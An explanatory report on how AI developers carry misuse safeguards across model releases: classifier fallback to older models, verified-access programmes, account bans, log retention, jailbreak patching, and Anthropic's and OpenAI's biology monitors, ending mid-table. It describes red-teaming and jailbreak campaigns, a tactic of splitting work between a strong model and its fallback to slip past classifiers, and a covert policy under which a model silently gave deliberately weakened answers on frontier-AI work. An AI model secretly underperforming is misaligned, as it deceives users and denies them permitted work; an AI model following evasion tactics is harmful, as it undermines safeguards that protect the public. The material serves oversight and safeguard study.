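A developer can make false positives less disruptive without changing the classifier. It can have an older model answer the flagged request, or it can give people whose work it has checked a version of the new model with fewer restrictions. With every release, the developer has to decide again which older model is safe enough to answer flagged requests and who may use the new model with fewer restrictions.

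### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes fallback for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A search result can therefore trigger a block even if the user's message is harmless.

If a classifier flags the request, the system runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

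For customers who build their own software on Claude, switching to a fallback model is off by default. A flagged request stops, and the response includes a reason code. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how to set up fallback on Anthropic's servers or in the customer's own program. A company that moves its product from an older model to Fable has to add this step, or some of its users will get no answer.

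To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. Someone who tries thousands of wordings against the biology classifier pays for every blocked attempt. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked by mistake can also be charged, although Anthropic says it charges only in the categories where false positives are rarest.

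### How much protection fallback gives

When a request is openly harmful, the older model's own refusals and classifiers can also block it. When a request is dual-use, the older model will often answer it, so fallback withholds only the additional help that the newer model could have given.

In an invented example, the newest model's help with dual-use virology is worth 100 points and the fallback model's help is worth 60. If the classifier catches 95% of such requests, the average help per request is

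0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 60 = 62.

Raising the catch rate to 99% lowers the average only to 60.4, while replacing the fallback model with one worth 80 points raises the average to 81. The choice of fallback model therefore affects the average far more in this case than a better classifier does.

Refusing these requests outright would not help much, because anyone can select the Opus model directly. The developer accepted most of the risk when it offered that model to the public. The fallback may still add some risk, because the older model takes over in the same conversation and can build on work the stronger model has already done. An attacker could have Fable do the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project and leave the flagged steps to Opus, and tests of Opus alone would miss this.

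### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Fable 5 originally sent all flagged biology and cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports. Anthropic expected its classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. By August 7, when Anthropic announced its narrower biology classifier, flagged biology requests were going to Claude Opus 5, while flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8.

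| Model the user chose | Model that answers flagged biology requests | Model that answers flagged cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 from August, and Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback for biology | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at long, realistic tasks that could lead to risky discoveries. Anthropic therefore gave it biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Scientists whose requests Fable flagged got better answers after the switch. Attackers could too, but they could already get those answers by choosing Opus 5 themselves.

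Claude Opus 5.5 was even more capable, and Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's. It would be a poor fallback for Fable because its classifiers would flag many of the same requests. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 still used Opus 5 for biology in November, although Opus 5.5 had been available since September.

Benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest what could have happened if Anthropic had always used the newest Opus model. Each Mythos model has the same underlying model as the Fable of the same number, but Mythos has looser safeguards.

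| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Rediscovering known software vulnerabilities | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |

Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and beat it on all three tests. With Opus 5.5 as the fallback and no extra classifiers on it, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 could have reached a model at least as capable as the one the safeguard was restricting. But these tests measure legitimate skills, and the gap in protein design is small. Opus 5.5 also looks much weaker than Mythos 5.2 in an exercise with expert teams, described in the system card and quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without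 it, compared with 8.4 days for the work with Opus 5.5.

Anthropic justified Opus 5 as a fallback partly by comparing it with Fable 5. If a fallback only has to be weaker than the newest model, the acceptable level of dangerous ability rises with every release, which a fixed limit would prevent. Anthropic seems to apply something closer to a fixed limit, since it did not make Opus 5.5 the fallback for Fable 5.2 even though Opus 5.5 is weaker.

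A fixed limit also means that users lose more when a classifier wrongly flags a request as the gap between the newest model and the old one grows. The developer must also keep the old model running and maintain its safeguards. More precise classifiers reduce the loss to users. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and the company says its safeguards are just as robust.

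Developers do not always carry fallback over from one release to the next. OpenAI, for example, used it for risky cyber requests to GPT-5.3-Codex but dropped it with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### The hidden restrictions in Fable 5

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, with one restriction that users could not see. It applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, rather than to weapons or cyberattacks. When the system detected such a request, Fable answered with deliberately reduced effectiveness and did not tell the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed the restriction. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic and argued that enforcing it this way avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms.

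Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to evade, because attackers can use a visible block to work out which wording to change. But researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research while sabotaging others who tried.

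The next day, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. That addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, because the restriction remained. Anthropic later put similar classifiers on Opus 5.5, which visibly falls back to Opus 5 for these requests.

Hidden restrictions would also make misuse safeguards harder to reuse. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its classifiers, but users can't report a block they don't notice. Outside testers could also mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the limit of the model's ability. The developer could then reuse a classifier on the next model without knowing that it wrongly blocks many requests.

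### What carries over from a verification programme

Anthropic's check of an organisation's identity, legitimacy and security doesn't depend on a particular model, so Anthropic need not repeat it for each release. ITPro reports that everyone with access to Claude Mythos Preview could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5 on the day Fable 5 launched. These users were mainly the cybersecurity partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release programme.

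The Cyber Verification Program gives security teams models with fewer cyber restrictions. At first, Anthropic added models to the programme one at a time. Organisations that used Opus 4.8 through the programme could also get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the programme initially excluded Opus 5.5. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised that Mythos-class models would join the programme after the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic later extended the programme to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 "and future models". This should spare security teams repeated applications, but Anthropic still has to decide what each new model may do for them.

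Verified access took longer to arrive for biology. Anthropic had been exempting some vetted organisations from its classifiers since 2025, but it developed a new programme with the US government for biology work with Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants on August 27, eleven weeks after Fable 5 launched. Until then, researchers in biology and chemistry had only Opus-class models for professional work. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for verified organisations but leaves the others in place, so a biology laboratory doesn't automatically get help with writing exploits.

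Governments can also override an earlier approval. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 even from customers it had vetted. The news site DIGIT reports that the government later lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations when it launched in September.

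OpenAI has a similar access programme for security professionals, which exempted members from some of the blocks introduced with GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI separately limited the most powerful cyber tools to a small group, so users approved for an earlier model did not necessarily get access to them.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report considers an attacker who gets approval as a trusted customer or steals such a customer's API key, the code that gives a program access to the model. The company hires firms to watch for leaked keys, especially those of exempt organisations. A stolen key becomes more dangerous when it unlocks a stronger model, even if the organisation's security has not changed, so there is good reason to reconsider access for each model.

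### Bans, account signals and logs

A ban applies to an account, so it can cover a successor model from the day it is released. Anthropic said in September that it had found cases in which its systems could have been used toward biological weapons development. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the claim met some scepticism. If Anthropic closed the accounts involved, their owners lost access to later models too. But a banned user can open another account. Anthropic says that people who copy its models by training other models on their answers often use thousands of fake accounts.

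Developers also use an account's history in less drastic ways. Anthropic says it is working to include "account trust signals" in the safeguards of Opus 5 and 5.5, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals in Astra to accounts it considers risky. These signals can help with a new model before anyone has used it. They may be less reliable when the model's abilities change, because years of harmless programming are weak evidence of why someone has started asking about toxins. Attackers could also steal or buy accounts with a good history.

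A developer can use a release to tighten the rules for everyone. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's record of its reasoning, a technique for copying that reasoning. Existing accounts kept the option but will lose it with future models.

Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for logs with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while paying users of earlier models could opt out of retention. iTnews reports that Anthropic wanted the data to detect new attacks and reduce false positives, and promised to delete it afterwards and not to train models on it. Fable 5.1 arrived twelve weeks after Fable 5. If Anthropic deleted the logs on schedule, those from almost all of the first eight weeks were gone by then. Whatever Anthropic had learned from them would have survived only in other records, such as descriptions of attacks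 or lists of closed accounts. Thirty days of logs would also cover only part of a weapons project that takes months.

Some customers' logs never reach Anthropic. Under its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer will store its own conversations, automated monitoring will run on them there, and the customer will do any human review by default. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. These arrangements protect confidential work but may leave Anthropic with fewer real examples for improving the next model's classifiers.

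### How quickly a jailbreak can be closed

A working example is the most reusable record of an attack. Anthropic has a language model write variations on a reported jailbreak, then adds them to the classifier's training data. To test this method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers and split them by date. Training on variations of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones, which the classifier had not seen in training, to about a twentieth. But both sets of prompts came from the same testing programme, so the result doesn't show how well the fixes would work against attacks on a successor model.

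Retraining and evaluating the classifier took less than three hours in that test, not counting any delay in deployment. Anthropic says it can often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. These longer periods are estimates, not records of how long real jailbreaks kept working.

Faster repairs allow safeguards to fail more often without increasing the share of time that attackers have a working jailbreak. If a public jailbreak stays open for T days and a new one appears every G days, attackers have one available T/G of the time, as long as the periods don't overlap. Anthropic expected this to be one day in five to ten. To stay within that range, new jailbreaks could appear no more often than every 50 to 100 days with ten-day repairs, or every five to ten days with one-day repairs.

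Anthropic also planned to run its offline monitors on the accounts of people in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to find jailbreaks. Because Anthropic knows which of them succeeded, it can measure how many successful attacks the monitors detect, then use those attacks to test the next model's monitors. Before the launch of Fable 5, testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but it means the programme gave Anthropic no universal jailbreak to train later classifiers on.

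## Anthropic's biological safeguards from Claude Opus 4 to the Mythos-class models

Since May 2025, Anthropic has reused one set of biological safeguards for each major release, with one large addition for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic first built its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. They have five parts: classifiers that block harmful exchanges in real time, exemptions for vetted customers, a bug bounty programme combined with intelligence on attackers, quick fixes for newly found jailbreaks, and security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic lists the same five parts in the system card for Fable 5.1, published sixteen months later, but their implementation has changed. By January 2026, for example, Anthropic had a production system that put an activation probe in front of an external classifier.

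| Release | Anthropic's judgement of biological ability | Reused | Added or changed | Biological testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out significant help with CBRN weapons | – | The ASL-3 set | Trial of attack planning, automated tests |
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, September 2025 to February 2026 | Still could not rule it out | ASL-3 set | Fewer false positives from Sonnet 4.5 on | Automated virology tests |
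| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | ASL-3 set | Access for selected partners only | Virology tests repeated |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, spring 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | ASL-3 set | No new type of biology safeguard | Virology tests repeated |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-1, near the border of CB-2 | ASL-3 set | Classifiers for most biology research, vetted access | Virology tests repeated, plus sequence design, red teaming and team exercises |
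| Opus 5, July 2026 | CB-1, weaker than Fable 5 on long research tasks | Safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | None of Fable 5's broader biology classifiers | Virology and sequence tests repeated |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | ASL-3 set and Fable 5's broader classifiers | Nothing new in biology | Most tests repeated, with a first group of less expert red-teamers |
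| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | The same as Fable 5.1 | Broader classifiers, new to the Opus line | Compared with Mythos 5.1 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Not CB-2 | The same two layers | About 40% fewer biology blocks | Exercise with expert teams on new tasks |

### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

ASL-3 is a level of protection, while CB-1 and CB-2 are levels of dangerous ability. In 2025, Anthropic gave ASL-3 protections to models that might cross the CBRN threshold. Later versions of its policy define levels of dangerous ability separately from protections. CB-1 resembles the old threshold in that both concern help for people with basic technical training, but CB-1 leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and covers only weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

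With a model at CB-2, a well-resourced team could design, test and deploy a new chemical or biological agent without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Anthropic no longer spends much effort deciding whether a new model is at CB-1. It writes in the Mythos 5 system card that it would place the model at CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. Anthropic therefore applies the ASL-3 safeguards to each strong successor almost automatically, and the virology tests only confirm a decision it would have made anyway.

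The definition of CB-2, the contested threshold, has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Verdicts of "not CB-2" from different months may therefore be based on different wording.

### Why safeguards for known weapons may not suit new ones

The constitution of a classifier for known weapons can name the agents and the steps for making them, and an attacker with basic training has to ask for those steps in some recognisable form. A new agent is harder to detect because it can't be named there in advance and the work of designing it looks like ordinary research.

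One of Anthropic's CB-2 tests shows the difficulty. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs viruses for gene therapy, gives the model a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible, without being told what the measurement is or where the sequences come from. A classifier reading this exchange couldn't tell whether the work was for a medicine or a weapon, because the text doesn't include that information.

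Unlike the novice attackers in Anthropic's ASL-3 case, who need steady help, a team of trained biologists could do most of the work itself and ask the model for help only when it got stuck. The team could also fill the gaps in an incomplete answer, so a jailbreak that is of little use to a novice could be very useful to an expert.

Anthropic believes that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The state would then have no classifiers to jailbreak. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security controls for Mythos 5 and says it is still developing protections against this threat. It doesn't think such states are making this a priority.

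For Fable 5, Anthropic addressed the first of these problems by blocking requests based on their subject instead of their specific hazard. A rule against most biology research still works when nobody can say which request is dangerous. It should also be easier to reuse on a successor model, since it doesn't depend on a list of the dangers that model might create.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

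Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but never made it generally available. Because of cybersecurity concerns, Anthropic gave the model only to partners working on defence.

Biological risk does not seem to have been the reason for the restriction. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, which implies that Mythos Preview had been an easier case. But the restriction also limited biological risk by keeping Mythos Preview from almost everyone who might misuse it. Anthropic could therefore put off deciding whether the ASL-3 classifiers were enough for a model of this class.

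Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, was about as strong on known pathogens as Mythos 5, which it released in June. The Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult questions about laboratory virology, many with images. Experts score 0.221 on average, while Mythos Preview scored 0.57 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic therefore needed broader safeguards in June partly because it planned to let the public use the model, and partly because of abilities that this test doesn't measure.

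### What Anthropic found in Mythos 5

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5, released with Fable 5 on June 9, was close to CB-2 came from an exercise on a harmless problem. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

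Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days to produce without AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is compatible with that conclusion, but with six teams it is also compatible with specialists keeping a modest advantage.

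A second piece of evidence came from a test on adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. Models had to predict which of 1,000 altered protein shells would assemble properly. When Anthropic supplied training data from a related but different virus, Mythos 5 kept performing well, while several earlier models did worse than without it. Anthropic saw this as a sign that Mythos 5 had better scientific judgement.

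Other results were evidence against the model meeting the CB-2 threshold. Five teams of three people, each with a biologist, tried to construct a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The red-teamers rarely considered the model's ideas new. The model also tended to carry out flawed plans even after noticing the flaws. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked.

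The company decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but close to it. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially improve their chances, and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

A rule that strictly tied safeguards to thresholds would have required only the ASL-3 safeguards for Fable 5, but Anthropic added a second layer. The inherited classifiers still block help with known weapons, and the new ones restrict frontier biology research. Vetted researchers were to get access to the same abilities through Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the remaining risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model.

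The new layer was the first part of the biological protection that Anthropic had to build specifically for stronger models. It was rougher than the part carried over from earlier models, and Anthropic had to retrain it in August.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Fable 5 offline. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce. According to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*, a summary of Anthropic's statement, it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

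Anthropic said it could not comply selectively, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, and it restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, after about 18 days. In response to the shutdown, the law firm Steptoe advised its clients not to let critical work depend on a single model.

The reported reason for the order was a cyber risk, not a biological one. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, which relies on 9to5Mac's reporting, the government believed it had a way around Fable 5's safeguards and treated the model's cybersecurity abilities as an export risk. Anthropic replied that the problem was "relatively simple" and that other public models already offered the same thing. The government had not published the full technical basis for its order, so outsiders can't judge who was right about how serious the problem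 was.

Although biology wasn't the cause, the suspension interrupted the first public use of the new biology classifiers. Anthropic had three days of ordinary traffic before the models went offline, and it announced the retrained classifier five weeks after the models returned. A developer that launches with a deliberately broad classifier needs real requests to narrow it, and the suspension probably delayed that work.

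### Later releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July with narrower biological safeguards than Fable 5, because it did worse on long research tasks. On shorter tests, the two models were hard to tell apart. Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test that summer. Opus 5 scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56 on the old version, but 0.55 to Mythos 5's 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and they would be a weak basis for choosing safeguards.

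For Fable 5.1, released on September 1, Anthropic reused both layers, presumably with the classifier it had retrained in August. It found modest gains over Mythos 5 but the same weaknesses and two others. Mythos 5.1 sometimes misrepresented a scientific paper's findings, and it wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff. A user needs expertise to catch either mistake, so Anthropic thinks the model can't replace an expert.

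Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist teams from generalist ones, and a generalist team scored highest for innovation. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The two rounds suggest that Mythos-class models remove most of the specialists' advantage on this problem, though the evidence is limited to eleven teams and one problem.

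For the first time, Anthropic also asked its own STEM fellows to try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. The model contributed substantially to their designs, but the plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. The September results do not include a repeat of the exercise in which five teams of three planned a catastrophe.

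The automated tests changed less, and some were becoming less useful. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Opus 4.7 at 0.82, because it gave shorter answers and skipped steps that the grading rewards. Anthropic didn't regard the lower score as a real loss of ability, and it is hard to believe that the company's strongest model was worse at the task than Opus 4.7. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81.

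Another test asks models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. In June, a model had to evade every screening method for at least one pathogen to reach Anthropic's high level of concern. In September, it had to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, which is much harder. The September card does not explain the change. Mythos 5.1 passed for one pathogen, so it was far below even the low level of concern, which requires success with all ten on at least one method. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a passing design would work in a laboratory.

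Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. In its system card, Anthropic reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests. Anthropic therefore reused Fable's broader safeguards for it, rather than those of its predecessor, Opus 5. A biologist who switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have had more requests blocked.

Anthropic released the next pair on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and again placed the model below CB-2.

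For this release, expert teams worked on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and on rare earths. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages of the system card quoted by thezvi. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, far below the average of 72.5 days for the rice plans in June. The tasks were different, so the lower estimate doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 is less useful than Mythos 5.

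### Outside criticism of the CB-2 verdicts

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

They argued that the verdict depends too heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. For example, in chemistry, three experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means advice comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. Two gave it about 3 and the third gave it 0. The average is 2 and the median is 3, so the choice of summary makes a large difference, and a fourth expert's rating could have changed the result again.

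The reviewers also suspected that the test on unidentified RNA sequences understates what the model can do. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's own results give some support to their suspicion, since Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. Anthropic made these changes together, so the results don't show how much the larger budget and the earlier attempts each contributed.

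The reviewers' most serious objection was that no outsider had checked Anthropic's overall judgement on biological risk. The research organisation METR had assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no comparable assessment for biology. The reviewers proposed giving an outside body all the unpublished data behind the judgement and letting it publish its own conclusion. SecureBio had done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

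An outside firm, Frontier Design Group, ran the rice exercise and gave its own interpretation of the results, which Anthropic shared. But running one exercise is different from reviewing the whole case. Most of the evidence against CB-2 consists of judgements about the model's ideas and planning, which readers can't check from a published score.

Anthropic's methods give another reason for an outside check. The red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without trained refusals, and Anthropic suspects that this version was worse at judgement and planning than the released model. Weaknesses in those two areas kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but concedes that the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence.

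Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before the release. This outside testing was broader, but it did not necessarily provide the independent biological assessment that the reviewers wanted. The blogger thezvi accepts that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have put it above that threshold. Otherwise, small improvements across releases could take a model past the threshold without any single test showing it.

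## Biological safeguards across releases at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections two months earlier. OpenAI has kept the basic design of its biological monitor through GPT-6 Astra, but it has changed the monitor's components and the range of products they cover.

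### The monitor in ChatGPT agent

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

The safeguards use a taxonomy that divides biological content into three groups. Weaponization help, such as advice on getting past DNA-synthesis screening, has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use help would let someone design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, although a vaccine developer may need the same help. Low-risk dual-use content covers general explanations that would not enable laboratory work. OpenAI trained the AI agent to refuse the first group and to leave out actionable detail in the second.

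A two-stage monitor enforces the same taxonomy. A fast topic classifier passes anything about biology to a reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see it. The monitor scans users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers in all of the agent's traffic. OpenAI later copied this monitor for cyber misuse.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 0.960 | 0.737 |
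| Reasoning model | Find dangerous content in conversations about biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Recall is the true-positive rate, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. About a quarter of the topic classifier's flags were wrong, but the reasoning model's errors matter more because it can block an answer. It missed about one dangerous item in six, and 35% of its flags were wrong. OpenAI tested it on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so it would probably miss a smaller share of dangerous requests in ordinary use.

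If both recall figures applied to the same requests and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80% (0.960 × 0.838). This is only a rough estimate because OpenAI measured the two stages on different test sets.

CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes the monitor's predecessor, a reasoning monitor that already ran on o3 and o4-mini. The UK AI Security Institute first attacked o3, which had an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. Weaknesses had therefore carried over to the new product along with the safeguards, but testing on the older model had exposed them before launch.

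Another testing group, FAR.AI, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. But it warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

OpenAI also tested account enforcement by sending two days of traffic from its paid attackers through the usual review process. The system queued every active attacker for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

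### The same monitor on GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that GPT-5's monitor used "the same models" as the one for ChatGPT agent, so OpenAI "did not conduct additional testing" on it. The card repeats the recall and precision figures from July, which accurately describe the old monitor but were not measured on GPT-5's answers.

Those answers could be expected to differ because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with safe completions, a method that rewards a helpful but harmless answer instead of an outright refusal. A model trained this way may write more high-level answers about dual-use biology, which a monitor has to distinguish from answers with too much detail. The monitor's test set already included borderline cases, but OpenAI does not report whether they resembled GPT-5's answers.

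OpenAI did retest the refusals, using the two sets of prompts from the ChatGPT agent card. It measured the share of answers that were safe without help from the monitor.

| Prompts | o3 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by people with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
| Difficult requests resembling real traffic | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

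New attacks on GPT-5 also provided some evidence about the inherited monitor. Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks of six types. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each type. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors. If the 58 were a random sample of such jailbreaks, the monitor's true miss rate could still be about 5%.

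In a separate campaign, 19 biologists reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. Three of these produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked those too. But the UK institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the card. These tests partly revalidated the safeguards, although OpenAI did not measure the monitor's recall again.

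OpenAI also appears to have reused evidence from a trial with novices. Before launching ChatGPT agent, it had people without a biology background take two one-hour quizzes, one on producing abrin, a plant toxin, and one on producing anthrax. They averaged 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on the abrin quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the anthrax quiz. The trial could detect only a large effect. The GPT-5 card cites a novice trial as a reason not to worry much about users who piece together dangerous information from harmless answers, but its section on safeguard testing describes no new trial. If OpenAI meant the earlier one, it is weaker evidence for GPT-5 than the monitor's detection figures, because a more capable model could help novices more under identical safeguards.

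### Wider coverage and more account controls

OpenAI listed GPT-5 Thinking, its pro setting and its mini version as covered by the GPT-5 monitor. It did not list the faster main model, which answered most questions in ChatGPT. According to TokenFeed, GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first of OpenAI's Instant models to count as High in biology. A developer can therefore have a working safeguard for months before a cheaper or faster model becomes capable enough to need it.

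GPT-5 was also the first model with High biological safeguards that OpenAI offered through its API, where other companies build products on the model. OpenAI may not know who sent a request through such a product, and a monitor inherited from ChatGPT would not have provided this information by itself. OpenAI therefore introduced a safety identifier, a label that a company attaches to each of its users. OpenAI can then ban one user without cutting off everyone else, or hold back a suspicious user's answers until the monitor has checked them. It can also withdraw access from companies that decline to use the identifier after repeated harmful requests.

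By the launch of Astra, OpenAI had more ways to respond to suspicious accounts. It could add monitoring, block requests more strictly or ask the user to apply for verified access before suspending the account. The programme for verified biologists, which OpenAI was still building in 2025, had become Trusted Access for Biology Research. It permits some dual-use help but keeps the monitoring and still blocks the most dangerous requests.

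### What OpenAI changed by GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6 introduced activation classifiers, and the security company NeuralTrust interprets the release as a shift in OpenAI's safety argument away from the model and towards the safeguards around it. OpenAI's later figures fit that interpretation. When tested without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol handled dangerous biology requests slightly less safely than GPT-5.5, though Astra reversed the decline.

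| Test of the model alone | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
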